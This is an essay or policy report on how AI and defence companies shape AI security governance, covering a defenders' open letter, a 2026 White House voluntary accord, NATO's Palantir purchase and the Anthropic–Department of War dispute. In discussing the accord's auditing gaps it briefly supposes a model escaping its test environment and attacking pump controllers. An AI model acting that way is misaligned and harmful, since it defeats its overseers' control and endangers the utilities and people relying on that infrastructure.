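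The letter argues that there is a short "defenders' window" in which AI can help repair old flaws before AI-powered attacks spread further. It asks every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and security companies to make AI-powered defence available to infrastructure operators. It calls on governments to coordinate across borders, impose consequences on attackers, and pay for protection where essential services lack money or staff. It also asks the developers of the most capable models to provide access, funding and training, and to ensure that autonomous AI systems remain traceable.

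Much of this is good advice, and some of it would cost the signatories money. They also blame ordinary problems such as weak log-ins and unpatched software, which AI companies could have ignored. But many signatories sell the kind of defence they want governments to pay for. Otto mentions no request for slower releases, mandatory incident reports or liability for developers whose models help an attacker.

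Suppose a water utility with 20 employees receives a grant of $60,000. It could buy a year of AI-powered monitoring, which would need someone to read the alarms, or it could replace the old remote log-in system for its pumps. Replacing the log-in system would probably do more for its security. But if the grant programme follows the theme of the letter's title and pays only for AI-powered tools, the utility can't use the grant for that. Officials who use the letter should keep its list of weaknesses and leave the choice of remedy open.

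### The one-page accord at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company now belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

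The accord is one page long and contains four voluntary steps. Each company should adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and give its oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking into systems. An independent external auditor then assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board evaluates the auditor's reports. The accord also suggests that turning these steps into law over time may make sense.

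Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, and left out the Federal Trade Commission (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That omission is odd, because breaking a public promise can count as deceiving consumers, which the commission polices.

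The accord has some value because a director who has received an auditor's written warning will find it hard to claim ignorance after an accident. Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that questions remain. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society, argued that only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

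Pascal is right about the accord's main weakness, which is that its reported terms don't specify who chooses the auditor, what standard the auditor applies or whether anyone outside the company sees the result. If an auditor found that a model could escape from its test environment and attack pump controllers, the board committee would have to evaluate the finding, but the accord gives water utilities no right to hear about it. The accord also treats the risks of AI mainly as a matter of controls inside each company, which leaves out questions such as who pays after a break-in or which military uses are acceptable.

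Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. A law based on the accord would therefore change little for them. A former congressional staffer described this strategy to Wei and colleagues in 2024, saying that a large company may want the law to match its existing practices so that it avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up.

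Voluntary commitments meant to be temporary can last for years. In July 2023 President Biden obtained such commitments from leading AI companies as an immediate measure while he pressed Congress for laws, according to Fortune (2023). More than three years later Congress was still deadlocked, and the new accord served as another stopgap. Officials who accept a voluntary agreement should give it an expiry date and schedule an independent review a few months before it.

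### What a supplier can withhold

A company's influence also depends on what would happen if it stopped supplying its product. Ukraine relies on SpaceX's Starlink satellites and their military counterpart, Starshield, for battlefield communications. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026) reports that restrictions on access to Starshield have raised concerns about private companies' influence over military operations. It doesn't specify who imposed the restrictions. Allies need to negotiate with Washington if the US government did, or get a better contract or another supplier if it was SpaceX. At NATO's technology conference in November, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads the command that plans future forces, called trust "the most important thing", including trust in AI agents and data sharing.

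NATO can buy software before a working group has advised on it, as its purchase from the American company Palantir shows. In March 2025 NATO's technology agency bought Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders make sense of battlefield data. NATO said the purchase took only six months from when it defined the requirement, whereas an industry study under the published 2006 timetable would take more than two years. By the time a working group recommends how NATO should choose such software, officers will have trained on this product and connected their data to it. The group will be inclined to write advice that the product can meet. There is no public sign that Palantir has used this position against NATO, and a force at risk of war has good reason to buy quickly, but NATO could still ask for a short independent review before it signs.

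The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War shows the limits of a supplier's power. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can cut a company off from defence work. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department almost immediately.

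Anthropic could withhold its permission but couldn't stop the department from turning to a rival, and the department still needed other suppliers even if it punished one. The two argued in a contract negotiation about how much control people should keep over weapons, which is the subject of NATO's principle of governability. European Allies had no part in it, although some may end up using the same models. The International Centre for Defence and Security argues that they need to be able to use military AI, particularly advanced models, without the United States. That would take years and leave them dependent on European suppliers instead.

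### The case for company members

The strongest argument for including company representatives is that they have knowledge officials lack. A navy that excludes the engineers who built its classifier will write a worse test for it, and Wei and colleagues regard industry participation as essential.

Company contributors also don't always get what would suit them. CISA's principles on AI in operational technology advise operators to consider simpler technology first, even though security firms contributed to the text. Government agencies wrote the text, which probably matters more than how many companies contributed.

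Rivalry also helps. If one manufacturer proposes a test that only an infrared camera can pass, a competitor that uses radar will quickly object. This protection disappears when all the companies want the same thing. Neither manufacturer will suggest that the navy buy fewer drones, and no AI developer gains from a broader duty to report its own failures. At the signing of the September accord, Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". That may be good for safety research, but officials can't rely on competitors to correct one another when they act together.

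Governments keep the final decision. In NATO, the Allies control any cooperation with industry, and officials lead the American task force. But a minister usually chooses from the options in a paper, and company representatives can influence which options it includes. If all three options involve buying drones, the minister is unlikely to consider using two sailors with a radar instead. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that governments are often very deferential to an industry when its companies appear to agree.

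### Which safeguards are worth having

Independent drafting is the best protection against companies setting the agenda, as the operational technology principles suggest. Officials or paid researchers write the first version, including the list of questions, and companies then correct it. This works only if the drafters understand the subject, so Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, with independent funding. A ministry with only one such expert should assign that person to the first two pages, which set the scope, and let others check the annexes.

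Disclosure is easier, and every group should require it. Groups should publish each member's employer, relevant investments and outside funding, and consultants should also name the clients they represent. Members with secret government work can disclose it to the chair alone. Disclosure lets readers see which recommendations to examine more closely, though it doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

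Balanced membership is harder to achieve than it looks. Adding one charity to a group of 20 companies changes the group's appearance more than its report, especially if the charity's only specialist has to work unpaid. The group could instead pay four people, one each from a port, a hospital, a small utility and a consumer organisation. At an illustrative €600 a day for ten days each, this would cost €24,000 a year. They should join before the group settles its scope, because after that they can only help answer questions that others have chosen.

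Published dissent is useful when a member has lost an argument, but it doesn't reveal questions that nobody raised. The group should also keep a public list of the subjects that members or outsiders proposed and the group declined, with a reason for each. An entry can be one line, such as "Fog: outside our mandate; the navy's safety office is responsible", which a reader can check by calling that office. If a subject is secret, an official from outside the group can review the list.

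Birhane and colleagues go further and point to calls in the tobacco, drug and oil industries for separating public from private interests, with binding rules for meetings between companies and officials. Full separation would be a mistake for AI security, because the manufacturer of a pump controller and the government may need to talk the same night a flaw is found. Binding rules on recording such contacts are more practical, and the record can stay confidential until the flaw is fixed.

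None of these safeguards helps much against a supplier that can withdraw its product. To protect itself against withdrawal, the navy needs a second supplier, a copy of the software that it can run on its own for some months, or at least a contract that requires long notice before any change in access. It has to obtain these terms before it signs, while the manufacturer still wants the sale.
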